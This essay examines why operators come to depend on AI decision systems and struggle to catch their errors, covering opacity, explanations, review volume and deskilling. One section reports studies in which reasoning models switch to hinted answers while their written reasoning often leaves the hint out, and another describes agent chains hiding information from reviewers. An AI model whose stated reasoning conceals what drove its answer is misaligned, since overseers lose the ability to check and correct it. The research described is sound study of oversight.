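# Complex AI decision systems: why operators are forced to depend on them and why their errors are hard to detect

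## What AI decision systems do and when reliance on them becomes forced

An AI decision system is software, together with its data and procedures, that produces or recommends decisions about individual cases, such as whether to grant a loan, which patient a doctor should see first, or whether a benefit claim looks fraudulent. Many are decision support systems, in which a person must approve the output before it is acted on. That person, the operator, may be a nurse, a caseworker, a bank clerk or a targeting officer. The operator formally makes the decision, but scholars have worried since the first learning machines about how much the operator can actually decide.

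A person sits at the end of the process partly because the law requires it. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review from the French data protection authority CNIL, cites Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which bars organisations from leaving decisions that significantly affect people to automated processing alone, with exceptions for consent, contracts and express legal provision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines such oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system's operation and output, and intervening when necessary, to reduce the risks of using it. A "human in the loop" is a person who approves individual outputs.

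### From data to action

A consumer loan shows the usual chain of steps. An applicant asks a German bank for credit, and the bank obtains a score from SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company. Software has computed this score, an estimate of creditworthiness, from data about the applicant such as earlier loans and missed payments. The bank's own rules turn the score into a recommendation, for instance to refuse the loan if the score is below a certain threshold. An employee either approves the recommendation or departs from it, which is called an override. The bank then pays out the money or sends a refusal letter.

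Other systems differ mainly in the middle of the chain. In a radiology example from Gaube and colleagues, the software analyses a head CT scan, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency clinician then interprets the images and decides on treatment. A language model replaces the number with text that summarises the case, proposes a decision and often gives reasons.

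In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that SCHUFA's credit scoring amounted to a fully automated decision, even though a bank employee formally made the decision. According to Barot, the Court did not regard the employees' role as meaningful because they were supposed to verify the score but systematically relied on it and never contested it.

A record with no overrides, though, could mean that the scores were right, that the employees never checked them, or that the employees had no way of doing anything else. Each case calls for a different response, though the first may call for none. The remaining terms distinguish these cases.

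### Errors and the words for them

Reliance means acting on the system's output. Following it when it is wrong is overreliance, and rejecting it when it is right is underreliance. Underreliance gets less attention but can do as much harm. Barot cites forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) in which participants who had watched an algorithm make mistakes switched to human forecasts, even though the humans' error rate was up to twice as high. Organisations should want what Gaube and colleagues call appropriate reliance, where the operator intervenes on the bad outputs and leaves the good ones alone.

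Overreliance produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, the operator does something wrong because the machine recommended it, as when a clinician treats a haemorrhage that is not there because the software highlighted a shadow. In an omission error, the operator misses something because the machine did not flag it, as when a clinician sends a bleeding patient home because the software highlighted nothing. A review limited to flagged scans, even by a senior radiologist, would find the false alarms but none of the missed bleeds.

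Language models can also hallucinate, meaning that they present false or invented content as fact. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns in a report on military decision support that language models can mislead users by presenting incorrect information confidently and by fabricating justifications. Fabricated justifications are arguably worse, because a careful operator would read the stated reasons to judge the recommendation.

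All of these terms presuppose a ground truth, the correct answer to a case, established independently of the system. Sometimes it is known quickly, and sometimes never. An essay in the magazine Eurozine observes that anyone can see today whether yesterday's weather forecast was right, but nobody will ever find out whether the simulation-based advice to ground European flights after the eruption of Eyjafjallajökull saved lives. In lending, the ground truth is only partly known, because a bank learns whether its borrowers repay but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. In other fields the ground truth is itself a judgement. Barot describes a 2021 psychiatry study by Jacobs and colleagues in which a recommendation counted as wrong when it diverged from the view of an expert panel. That standard is sensible, but only about as reliable as the panel. Operators who get the correct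 answers late, or never, cannot learn from experience which outputs to distrust.

### The test of forced dependence

Dependence on an AI system is fully forced when the operator cannot, in practice, check its output, do the task without it, or refuse its output without penalty. An operator who can still do one of these has some alternative to full dependence, though it may be a poor one. A right of override in the manual does not count as an alternative if the operator has no time to use it during the working day.

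This pattern predates machine learning. *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, an MIT master's thesis (Rosenberg, 1980), described all three conditions in the offices and command posts of the time. The thesis is good evidence that people recognised the pattern early, but it relies on argument and observation and has no measurements, so it tells us little about how common the pattern was.

Rosenberg wrote that constraints of time and money prevent most users from verifying the output on which they base decisions. The thesis quotes John Kemeny, then president of Dartmouth College, who considered it simple economics that a salaried man cannot spend a week doing by hand what a computer does in five minutes. Rosenberg answered that when a decision is vital, as in military command, nobody can risk unjustified dependence. That is a fair answer, but it does not give users the time they need to check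 the output.

People can sometimes check a program's output without understanding the program. Rosenberg gives the example of MACSYMA, a large system for solving problems in integral calculus. Most of its users knew nothing about its code but could still catch its mistakes because they knew the mathematics it implemented. A bank clerk using a credit score may know just as little about the software, but has no comparable theory of who repays loans and so cannot check the score.

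Rosenberg observed that people often come to depend on a system too much to consider going back to older methods. When such a system has a fault that nobody can trace, or that costs too much to repair, its users must either abandon it or adapt their behaviour to its quirks. Most will probably adapt, because an office that has let its experienced caseworkers go cannot return to deciding cases by hand at short notice. Even the caseworkers who remain may have lost the skill, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of automation" (1983).

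Operators can be unable to refuse a system even when the penalty for refusing is informal. Rosenberg reported that people who suggested checking up on computers looked behind the times and might miss promotion for it. Barot adds that if the organisation holds the algorithm responsible for a decision, departing from it may seem risky to the operator, who alone would be blamed for a mistaken override.

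The conditions interact. According to Gaube and colleagues, an operator can intervene only with both the understanding to recognise when action is needed and the control to carry it out. An operator who may refuse the system's outputs but cannot check them has to guess which ones to refuse, while one who can check them but is afraid to refuse will find errors and pass them on. Both carry responsibility without the means to prevent harm, and Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements create an illusion of human control.

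Forced dependence is easily confused with automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. Experiments have found this bias even in people who had the means to check. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a tireless and suspicious operator would have caught the errors. If so, the cause was the actual operator's attitude; otherwise, it was the situation. Barot's account of the SCHUFA case does not establish which was the cause at the banks. In real workplaces the two also reinforce each other. Barot notes that people with very little time to deliberate follow the algorithm's suggestions closely, by a reflex that saves mental effort.

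### Chosen trust

It is hard to define forced reliance by the inability to check alone. A patient cannot check a good doctor's diagnosis, but few people would say the patient is forced to depend on the doctor. As the Eurozine essay points out, everyone relies on black boxes, including programmers, who trust the hardware and most of the code beneath their own. If ignorance were enough, nearly all of modern life would count as forced dependence, and the term would be useless.

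The patient's situation differs on the other two conditions. The patient can seek a second opinion, decline the operation or change doctors without punishment. The patient can also ask for reasons and get them from someone who is accountable for them.

Rosenberg also argued that trust between people rests on shared human experience, which gives each some basis for understanding the other, and that no such basis exists between a person and a machine. This seems less convincing as a reason to withhold reliance. People trust surgeons largely for their training and their record, and a decision system can have a record too. A bank employee who has seen a well-tested score do better than the bank's own staff, and who follows it while free to do otherwise, is in much the same position as a surgeon's patient. Dependence on a human being can also be forced, as when an injured climber has only one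 surgeon within reach. Forced dependence is not always harmful, either. Someone who has to follow a system that is nearly always right will mostly do well, and is harmed mainly when the system is wrong.

### Wiener and Weizenbaum

The worry about speed goes back at least to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) took his evidence from checkers programs that adjusted their own strategy using the record of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, they could beat the person who had programmed them. Wiener allowed that people might in principle come to understand any machine they built, but he argued that this could happen after the machine had finished its task, when human criticism would come too late to matter.

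Wiener then argued that being able to switch a machine off is useless unless people know when it needs stopping, because human action depends on feedback. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which patients cannot stand, even if their muscles are sound, because they no longer sense their body's position. If a machine handles data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. In the terms used above, the owner was free to refuse but could not check in time. Wiener based his argument on game-playing programs and analogies, and had no data on operators at work.

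Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA and later supervised Rosenberg's thesis, thought Wiener's possibility had become fact by the 1970s. Eurozine quotes at length from the chapter on incomprehensible programs in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), where he blamed the way organisations build software. Teams put large systems together over many years, and most of the original programmers have left by the time a system goes into use, so no person or small group understands how it works. Weizenbaum wrote that systems meant to help people decide had "surpassed the understanding of their users and become indispensable to them".

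Weizenbaum concluded that nobody can know the criteria behind the decisions, and that nobody can safely change them, because a substantial modification to a system that no one understands is likely to break it, perhaps beyond repair. He wrote, "Such computer systems can therefore only grow." In a passage reproduced in Rough Type's *Eliza’s world*, he wrote that a computer becomes indispensable to a structure once it is thoroughly integrated with it and enmeshed in its vital parts. In his view, this had little to do with how well the computer performed, so even a mediocre system could become indispensable. He had already argued in a 1972 *Science* article, quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, that once no human is responsible for the machine's output, there is "no basis on which one can challenge" it.

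Weizenbaum allowed that even huge systems could be comprehensible if they modelled a very robust theory, as Rosenberg found MACSYMA did. No comparably robust theory exists for credit, welfare or warfare.

### A claims office

Whether operators can check an AI system's recommendations depends partly on how many there are and how much time reviewers have. In an invented example, an AI system at a claims office issues 2,000 recommendations a day, each to pay or refuse one claim. Full investigations would show that 2% of these recommendations are wrong. The office has 10 reviewers who each work 7 hours a day, and one of them must approve or override each recommendation before the claim is settled. The wrong recommendations look like the right ones and arrive in no particular order. The reviewers are competent and want to find the errors.

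## Why operators cannot see how a recommendation was reached

A reviewer in the claims office who wanted to find wrong recommendations might start by asking how the system reached each one, but in most cases could not find out. Researchers call this opacity, meaning that a person cannot discover how or why a system reached its output. Opacity has several causes, and removing one leaves the others in place.

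### Secrecy, expertise and scale

In 2016, the technology researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity. The first is secrecy. A credit-scoring company may hide its formula from competitors, and from applicants who could use it to game their scores. The second is lack of expertise, since few bank clerks can read code. The third comes from machine learning. Software adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the model's outputs fit past examples, so nobody writes the rule that the model applies. A single weight rarely corresponds to anything a clerk would recognise, such as a missed payment.

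Court-ordered disclosure and hired experts do little about the scale and form of a model. As Wood and Rebera (2026) point out in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, a specialist with the right training may still fail because the model has too many connections to examine. Developers may also retrain it within weeks, before anyone has finished reviewing the old version. Wood and Rebera call this opacity in practice. They hold that almost every system trained on large datasets is also partly opaque in principle, meaning that no user or developer is in a position to understand it. That claim is harder to assess because it rests partly on the possibility that researchers do not yet know the underlying mathematics, and they may later learn it. With either kind of opacity, an operator who has a few minutes per case cannot work out how the system reached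 its recommendation.

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives the standard philosophical definition of opacity. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements, roughly those that bear on whether the result is justified. It is essentially opaque if the person, being human, could never know them all. Humphreys thought that most simulations are essentially opaque because they run through too many steps too quickly for any group of people to reproduce.

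A complete record of a system's steps would not necessarily show operators how it reached a recommendation. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that could follow every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and Weinberg asked how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Bank clerks given the full list of a model's weights would be in much the same position.

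Other philosophers have disputed the definition. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, considers it too narrow. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some of the opacity in machine learning does not arise from the limits of the person examining the system. If that is right, training operators will not remove that opacity.

### Entangled inputs

Operators can sometimes learn how a system tends to behave without understanding how it works. A clerk may notice over the years that a system scores self-employed applicants too harshly, and allow for it. This knowledge goes out of date quickly with learned models, because a change to one input can alter the effect of all the others.

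Suppose a bank uses a simple model to predict repayment from an applicant's income and savings, measured on the same scale. In the training data the two rise and fall together, so the model might give each a weight of 0.5. The bank then stops collecting savings figures and retrains the model, which now gives income a weight of about 1. Although nobody meant to change how income counts, a pensioner with large savings and a small income, who used to score in the middle, now scores near the bottom.

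Adding an input can have a similar effect, as can a shift in the incoming data once the model has adapted to it. Two weights are easy to follow, but real models may have hundreds of inputs and far more weights, and nobody can trace by hand how those weights shift. Weizenbaum complained that people dared not change the large programs of the 1970s, but developers change learned models all the time, and a clerk may keep correcting for a fault that the last update removed.

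### From a single score to a chain of agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how oversight has become harder since systems that gave the operator a single number, such as a credit score. A language model produces pages of text or code, which may contain hallucinations and often have no single correct answer to compare them with. AI agents are systems built on language models that carry out many steps and use tools with little human direction, so the operator also has to oversee the steps that lead to the output. One model may draw up a plan, another carry it out and a third evaluate the result, and their exchanges can obscure important information before a person sees anything. The steps also happen faster than anyone can review them. Mitchell and colleagues note that an operator may be unable to tell even why an agent chose a particular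 tool or changed its plan.

In the claims office, an AI agent might look up the policy, search for earlier claims, ask a second model to estimate the repair cost and then write a recommendation. The reviewer sees only "refuse" and three sentences of reasons. If the search returned the file of another customer with the same surname, the log probably contains the error, but the reviewer would have to find it among several thousand words.

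Linked systems can also make a conclusion look better supported than it is. In *Technology and tactics*, Assaad and Williams (2026) imagine a system that advises a government on whether to use military force. One set of models looks for signs of escalation in sensor data, and another picks out unusual items in intelligence reports and news. Both feed a threat analysis, which goes to the decision-maker and to a third set of models that proposes strategies. The decision-maker receives an assessment and a plan that seem to agree, although the plan is based on the assessment. This example is hypothetical, and Mitchell and colleagues likewise argue from earlier research without measuring how much harder each stage makes oversight. Still, each added stage seems to make oversight harder, because the operator would have to see one more step.

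### What an explanation has to do

Developers have tried to reduce opacity by attaching explanations to outputs. To help an operator catch errors, an explanation should be faithful (give the real cause of the output) and let the operator tell right outputs from wrong ones, but it can do one without the other.

A bank could accurately tell its clerk that a loan applicant's postcode lowered the score by 40 points, but the clerk would still not know whether people in that postcode repay less often, or whether this applicant will repay the loan. If a language model recommends refusing an insurance claim and cites a clause that excludes flood damage, however, the reviewer can check the clause and the cause of the damage. The reviewer can then judge whether the refusal is right without knowing how the model produced the recommendation.

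Sometimes the operator needs no explanation. Wood and Rebera describe a security system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. The guard watches the video, sees no weapon and takes no action, without learning why the software made the mistake. For a single case, independent evidence is more useful than a faithful explanation. Faithfulness matters when operators want to know whether the system discriminates or which cases it is likely to get wrong, because a plausible but false reason would lead them to expect errors in the wrong cases.

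### Stated reasoning and real causes

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which appears to give operators the explanation they need. Researchers test whether this text is faithful to how the model reached its answer by adding a hint to the question. If the hint changes the answer, it should appear in faithful reasoning.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 reasoning models whose trained weights are public. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice exam questions, first without hints and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer, such as a line claiming that a Stanford professor favoured it. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the answer named in a written hint. Another language model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale,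 and larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often.

The model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in 79.4% of cases when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but in only 35.5% when it was presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation. The nearest office equivalent of the second kind of hint might be a note recording how somebody decided the case last time, which is common in case files.

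The exact percentages deserve little weight because they depend on how the cases were judged. Young also used a second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models. With this method, the overall rate was 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint was 97.3% instead of 53.9%. Young compared the two methods with each other but did not have people grade the cases. Under both methods, Seed-1.6-Flash left out the hint most of the time.

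Operators may see even less than this, because many products show only the final answer or a summary of the reasoning. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young took 10,506 cases where a model had given the hinted wrong answer and searched the reasoning and the answers separately for words connected with the hint. In 55.4% of cases such words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in another 11.8% they appeared in neither, so someone reading only the answers would have found none of these words in about two-thirds of cases. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, 93% of the reasoning texts contained a relevant word, but none of the 819 answers did. A word search is imprecise, because it misses paraphrases, and words on Young's lists such as "source" and "evaluation" can appear for unrelated reasons.

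Researchers also dispute whether leaving out the hint makes reasoning unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a mention proves little, since the model may mention a hint that didn't influence its reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes several ways a hint could affect reasoning. It might cause a blatant logical error that the model would otherwise have avoided, or it might add a slight bias that builds up over many sentences, mostly without trace. In the second case, each sentence could be a real step towards the answer, but the hint would bias which considerations came up.

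This dispute matters less to a claims reviewer than to someone studying how models work. If an old note in the file has influenced the recommendation and the stated reasons do not mention it, nothing in particular prompts the reviewer to check the note. How often this happens in casework is unknown, because Young's tests used exam questions and deliberately misleading hints.

### Experiments with explanations

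Explanations also have to improve operators' decisions. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Participants did better with the AI's help, but adding explanations did not improve their results further.

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) examined why this might happen. In an online experiment, 200 people judged whether each of 12 cars was priced above or below $15,000, with recommendations from a machine learning model. Of these, 102 also saw explanations of how the car's features had contributed to the model's estimate, and 98 did not. The researchers had altered some of the model's inputs so that half of its recommendations were wrong. Nobody learned during the experiment whether their answers were correct.

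The researchers counted harmful switches, in which a participant gave up a correct first judgement for a wrong recommendation, and helpful switches, in which a participant gave up a wrong first judgement for a correct recommendation. Participants made an average of about 1.0 harmful switch and 0.6 helpful ones each. After the 12 cars, they answered a questionnaire about how clear the system's reasoning had seemed, how competent the system was and how responsible it was for the outcome.

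People who saw explanations rated the system as more transparent, and people who rated it as more transparent made more harmful switches. In the statistical model, the net effect of perceived transparency (a coefficient of +0.173) combined two opposing influences. Among people who trusted the system equally and held the same view of its responsibility, higher perceived transparency went with fewer harmful switches (−0.255). But people who found the system more transparent also tended to think it more competent and assign it more of the responsibility, and these attitudes together went with more harmful switches (+0.428).

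This is weaker evidence against explanations than it may seem. The experiment varied only whether participants saw explanations, and the correlation between seeing them and making harmful switches was 0.105, too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 200. The rest of the evidence comes from participants' ratings of the system's transparency after the task, and some may have rated it highly because they had followed its advice.

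Perceived transparency was also associated with more helpful switches, by almost exactly the same amount (+0.174). Because the system was right nine times out of ten, people who switched more readily would mostly have gained. But the similarity of the two effects should worry designers. Participants who felt that they understood the system followed it more, but they were no better at telling its good recommendations from its bad ones, which is what operators need an explanation to help them do.

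### Reliability without understanding

Perhaps operators can do without explanations. Aspirin helped patients, so doctors had good reason to prescribe it for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. Humphreys mentions a similar question that philosophers have long debated: whether users of a scientific instrument must know what happens between input and output to know that the display is accurate.

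In 2018, the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended a view of this kind for computer simulations, which they called computational reliabilism. It holds that people are justified in believing the output of an opaque process if the process reliably produces correct results. Evidence of reliability can come from software tests, checks that the results hold up when the assumptions vary, the history of successes and failures, and expert judgement.

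This is a strong argument. A record of 10,000 checked cases is better evidence than a plausible explanation, and people who insist on understanding everything they use would have to give up most medicines. The usual objection, that a track record covers only cases like those tested, also applies to aspirin and surgeons, so it is not decisive on its own, although it is stronger against AI decision systems.

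A drug's chemistry stays the same from year to year, but developers retrain models, and because the inputs are entangled, a small update can change outputs throughout. The old record then describes a system that is no longer in use. Knowing the mechanism also helps people judge which new cases are like the old ones. A doctor who knows that the kidneys clear a drug from the body can expect trouble in a patient with kidney failure, even if the trials included no such patient. The operator of an opaque system has no comparable way to tell which differences matter. The model in the car experiment had classified 98% of 1,000 test cases correctly, but that figure did not indicate the errors that Matschak and colleagues provoked by deliberately altering its inputs. Ordinary changes in the data would probably do less damage.

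For some systems, nobody can assemble an adequate record. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers cannot list every sequence of actions an agent might take, and that most organisations cannot afford to test multi-step behaviour thoroughly. Assaad and Williams argue that a realistic test of a military system may be impossible until leaders have made the decision and its consequences have followed. The reliability argument works best for an office that handles many similar cases, keeps the same version of its system and soon learns the correct answers. Weather forecasters are close to this position, while lenders are further from it because they learn only some of the correct answers.

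The system's reliability is a good reason for the claims office to use it, but reviewers still have to find its mistakes. Even if they know for certain that 98% of its recommendations are right, they don't know which 2% to override. A reviewer with no other information would do best to accept every recommendation, and the review would then catch no errors. To do better, the reviewer has to check the evidence in each claim, which takes time.

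## How volume, speed and lost skills remove the choice to disagree

The claims office's 10 reviewers have a total of 4,200 working minutes a day for 2,000 recommendations, or 2.1 minutes per claim. Suppose a reviewer needs 20 minutes for a real check, which means reading the file, comparing the policy with the damage and perhaps phoning the repair shop. The office can then check 210 claims a day, or 10.5% of them, and has to settle the other 1,790 as the system recommends. On an average day, about 4 of the 40 wrong recommendations are among the checked claims, and the office follows the other 36 or so.

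More diligent reviewing would help very little. Reviewers who worked twice as fast without missing anything would still find only about 8 of the 40 errors. They could instead spend the available two minutes on every claim, which is long enough to confirm that the policy number matches and the stated reasons make sense. That would catch obvious errors, but the wrong recommendations in this office look correct.

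Checking every claim for 20 minutes would take 40,000 minutes a day, which is work for about 95 reviewers. If deciding a claim by hand also takes about 20 minutes, the office would need the same 95 people with no system at all. The system therefore saves labour only because the reviewers leave most of its recommendations unchecked. Managers who cut the staff to 10 have also limited how much checking can happen, even if they never calculated the limit. This does not apply where checking is much quicker than deciding, such as when a reviewer can look up a cited clause in a minute.

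### Twice the output, the same reviewers

Software companies are unusually good places to measure what people do when they have more work than they can review, because the companies' tools record every review. A programmer submits each code change as a pull request, and a colleague normally reads and approves it before anyone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within 12 months.

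The company roughly met its goal. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The total volume grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

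The remaining human review also became less thorough. The share of pull requests that received a review with a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about 50%. The median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals. Reviewers apparently could do only a fixed amount of careful reading, and they approved most of the extra pull requests without comment.

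If this had let many more bad changes through, developers should have had to undo more of them, but the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. The merge rate fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%. After submitting an AI-labelled change, an author was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same part of the code base. AI-labelled changes also drew about 9% more human comments than comparable changes by the same author in the same month, so reviewers were not singling them out for less scrutiny.

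He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. They also warn that their measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain, and that growing volume dilutes the share of reversals. Much of the old reviewing may have caught little, in which case the company lost less than the percentages suggest. The data are good evidence that higher volume reduces checking, at least in one company that was keen on AI, but weak evidence that the reduced checking did harm.

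Reviewers elsewhere seem to be reading less closely too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with notable AI projects and finds that human comments per thousand lines of code fell for every kind of pull request, including those with no trace of AI. The rate of human review was lower for pull requests with traces of AI, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but weighting the figures by contributor removes this gap, so a few prolific contributors may have produced it.

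### Decisions that expire

The claims office could solve its problem by paying for more staff, because a claim can wait until tomorrow. More staff may not help when a decision is urgent. For example, if a commander has 90 seconds to respond to an incoming drone and a proper check takes 20 minutes, extra staff help only if they can divide the check among themselves.

Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, tried to work out what officers would do in that position. Their essay *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* appeared in the college's online journal, War Room. (Some copies carry dates as late as 2026, but a follow-up article by Gerras, Hill and Spahr (2024) places the series in September 2024.) The title refers to an episode of the sitcom *I Love Lucy* in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up. When they can't keep up, they hide chocolates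 in their mouths and clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates, so she orders the belt to go faster.

Hill and Gerras expect sensors and unmanned weapons to generate decisions faster than officers can make them. As the queue grows, the recommendations waiting in it go out of date. Officers can't turn to the people around them, who have the same problem, and giving up goes against military culture, so Hill and Gerras expect them to improvise. Some will bundle decisions by approving one plan that contains many smaller choices the software has made, while others will defer to the software, accepting each recommendation without the scrutiny that procedure requires.

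Other operators may change the system's settings without permission. They might mark urgent decisions as routine, extend deadlines, ask for summaries instead of full data, or let the software handle more cases alone. These changes all clear the queue, and the record still shows that a human decided. Commanders who judge the process by whether the queue clears will have no reason to slow it down.

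This is a forecast, and the essay contains no measurements from exercises or combat. The closest it comes to evidence is two quotations about Lavender, an AI-enabled system Israel has reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. One intelligence officer said the targets never ended because of the system, and that another 36,000 were waiting. Another reported spending 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day, and having "zero added value as a human" beyond a stamp of approval. At 20 seconds each, one officer could get through 36,000 targets in 200 hours. At 20 minutes each, the same work would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work.

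The Israeli army disputed this account. In statements to the press in April 2024, it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, denied that it was a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. 20-second approvals could still have happened under this rule, and there is no public record of review times to show how common they were.

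Even if the officers' accounts are accurate, they fit the volume problem better than the speed problem. A list of 36,000 names is a backlog, and the quotations do not show that officers had to make each decision within seconds. The second officer also said that the short reviews saved a lot of time. That could describe pressure from above, which would make the dependence forced, or just a convenient habit.

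Hill and Gerras conclude that military systems capable of lethal decisions without human intervention are probably inevitable, since human approval would cause delay and add little. But even if rushed officers add little, the software's choices may still be bad. In a War Room podcast, their War College colleagues Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf drew a different lesson from wargames and warned against letting machines rush people into decisions. Slowing down may lose the battle when an enemy sets the pace, but a military that built a fast targeting process for its own convenience can run it more slowly.

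### Skills that fade with disuse

An operator with enough time may still be unable to do the task without the system. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument for this, based on process plants and aircraft. The argument starts with a designer who sees human operators as unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with whatever the designer could not automate, usually watching the machinery and taking over when something goes wrong.

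Taking over requires skill. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with very few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. These skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again. Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves largely by acting on it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute.

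The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing when they take over. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. The process is usually already behaving strangely by then, so the operator needs more skill than usual, even though the automation has left them less skilled.

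Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" to monitor a computer that was installed because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person. The person cannot follow its decisions in real time and can judge only whether they seem acceptable. If people's judgement was not good enough for the original task, it is hard to see why it should be good enough to judge the computer's decisions.

The argument applies fairly well to office work. A claims reviewer who decided cases by hand for 15 years may notice at once that a repair estimate is too high for a car of that age. A new recruit who has only approved recommendations has had little chance to learn this. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. An office might therefore be best at checking its system in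 the first year, and managers who judged human review by that year would be too optimistic. However, Bainbridge mostly reasoned from research on industrial skills and did not measure how fast operators lost theirs.

### Colonoscopy after three months with AI

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) tried to measure such a decline. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors' performance is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. The researchers used data from four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres then used it on some days but not on others, so the researchers could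 compare examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with those without AI in the three months after.

Nineteen doctors, each with more than 2,000 previous colonoscopies, carried out the examinations. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) before AI was introduced to 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. The drop of 6.0 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so the true drop could be small or very large. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, detection fell at all four centres, but by very different amounts.

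The later patients were slightly younger than the earlier ones (a median of 59 years, compared with 62), which would lower the rate, and more of them were men (45.4%, compared with 38.0%), which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But the study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so other changes that winter could have contributed. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, cautioned against concluding that AI alone had caused the drop.

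Two other results make the finding less alarming. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a difference that chance could explain, and the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 and 0.063). *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, also describes that study as a reassuring signal about AI-assisted colonoscopy.

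If the drop is real, lack of practice is a doubtful explanation. After AI was introduced, the doctors still did about 47% of the examinations in the data without it (648 of 1,382), and people with decades of experience seem unlikely to lose a skill in three months while practising that often. They may instead have got used to a marker on the screen drawing their attention, and searched less actively when they worked without it. Such a change of habit would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but the study cannot show which explanation is right.

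A drop in doctors' unaided detection would make the software harder to give up. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If that gain applied to the Polish centres, a clinic that started at 28.4% would reach 36.5% with the software. Switching it off would lower detection by 8 points if the doctors had kept their old performance, but by 14 points if they had dropped to 22.4%. These figures come from different patients, so the calculation is only an illustration. Patients are still better off with the software while it works, and the drop in unaided detection matters mainly when the software fails or meets a growth it cannot recognise.

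### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and claim that overseeing them weakens the skills that oversight requires. A person who approves an agent's steps all day has fewer chances to look for evidence or work through a problem. Repeated requests for permission also produce what they call approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. They cite research on experienced developers who took a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and often work, but the developers become less familiar with the code and find it harder to fix.

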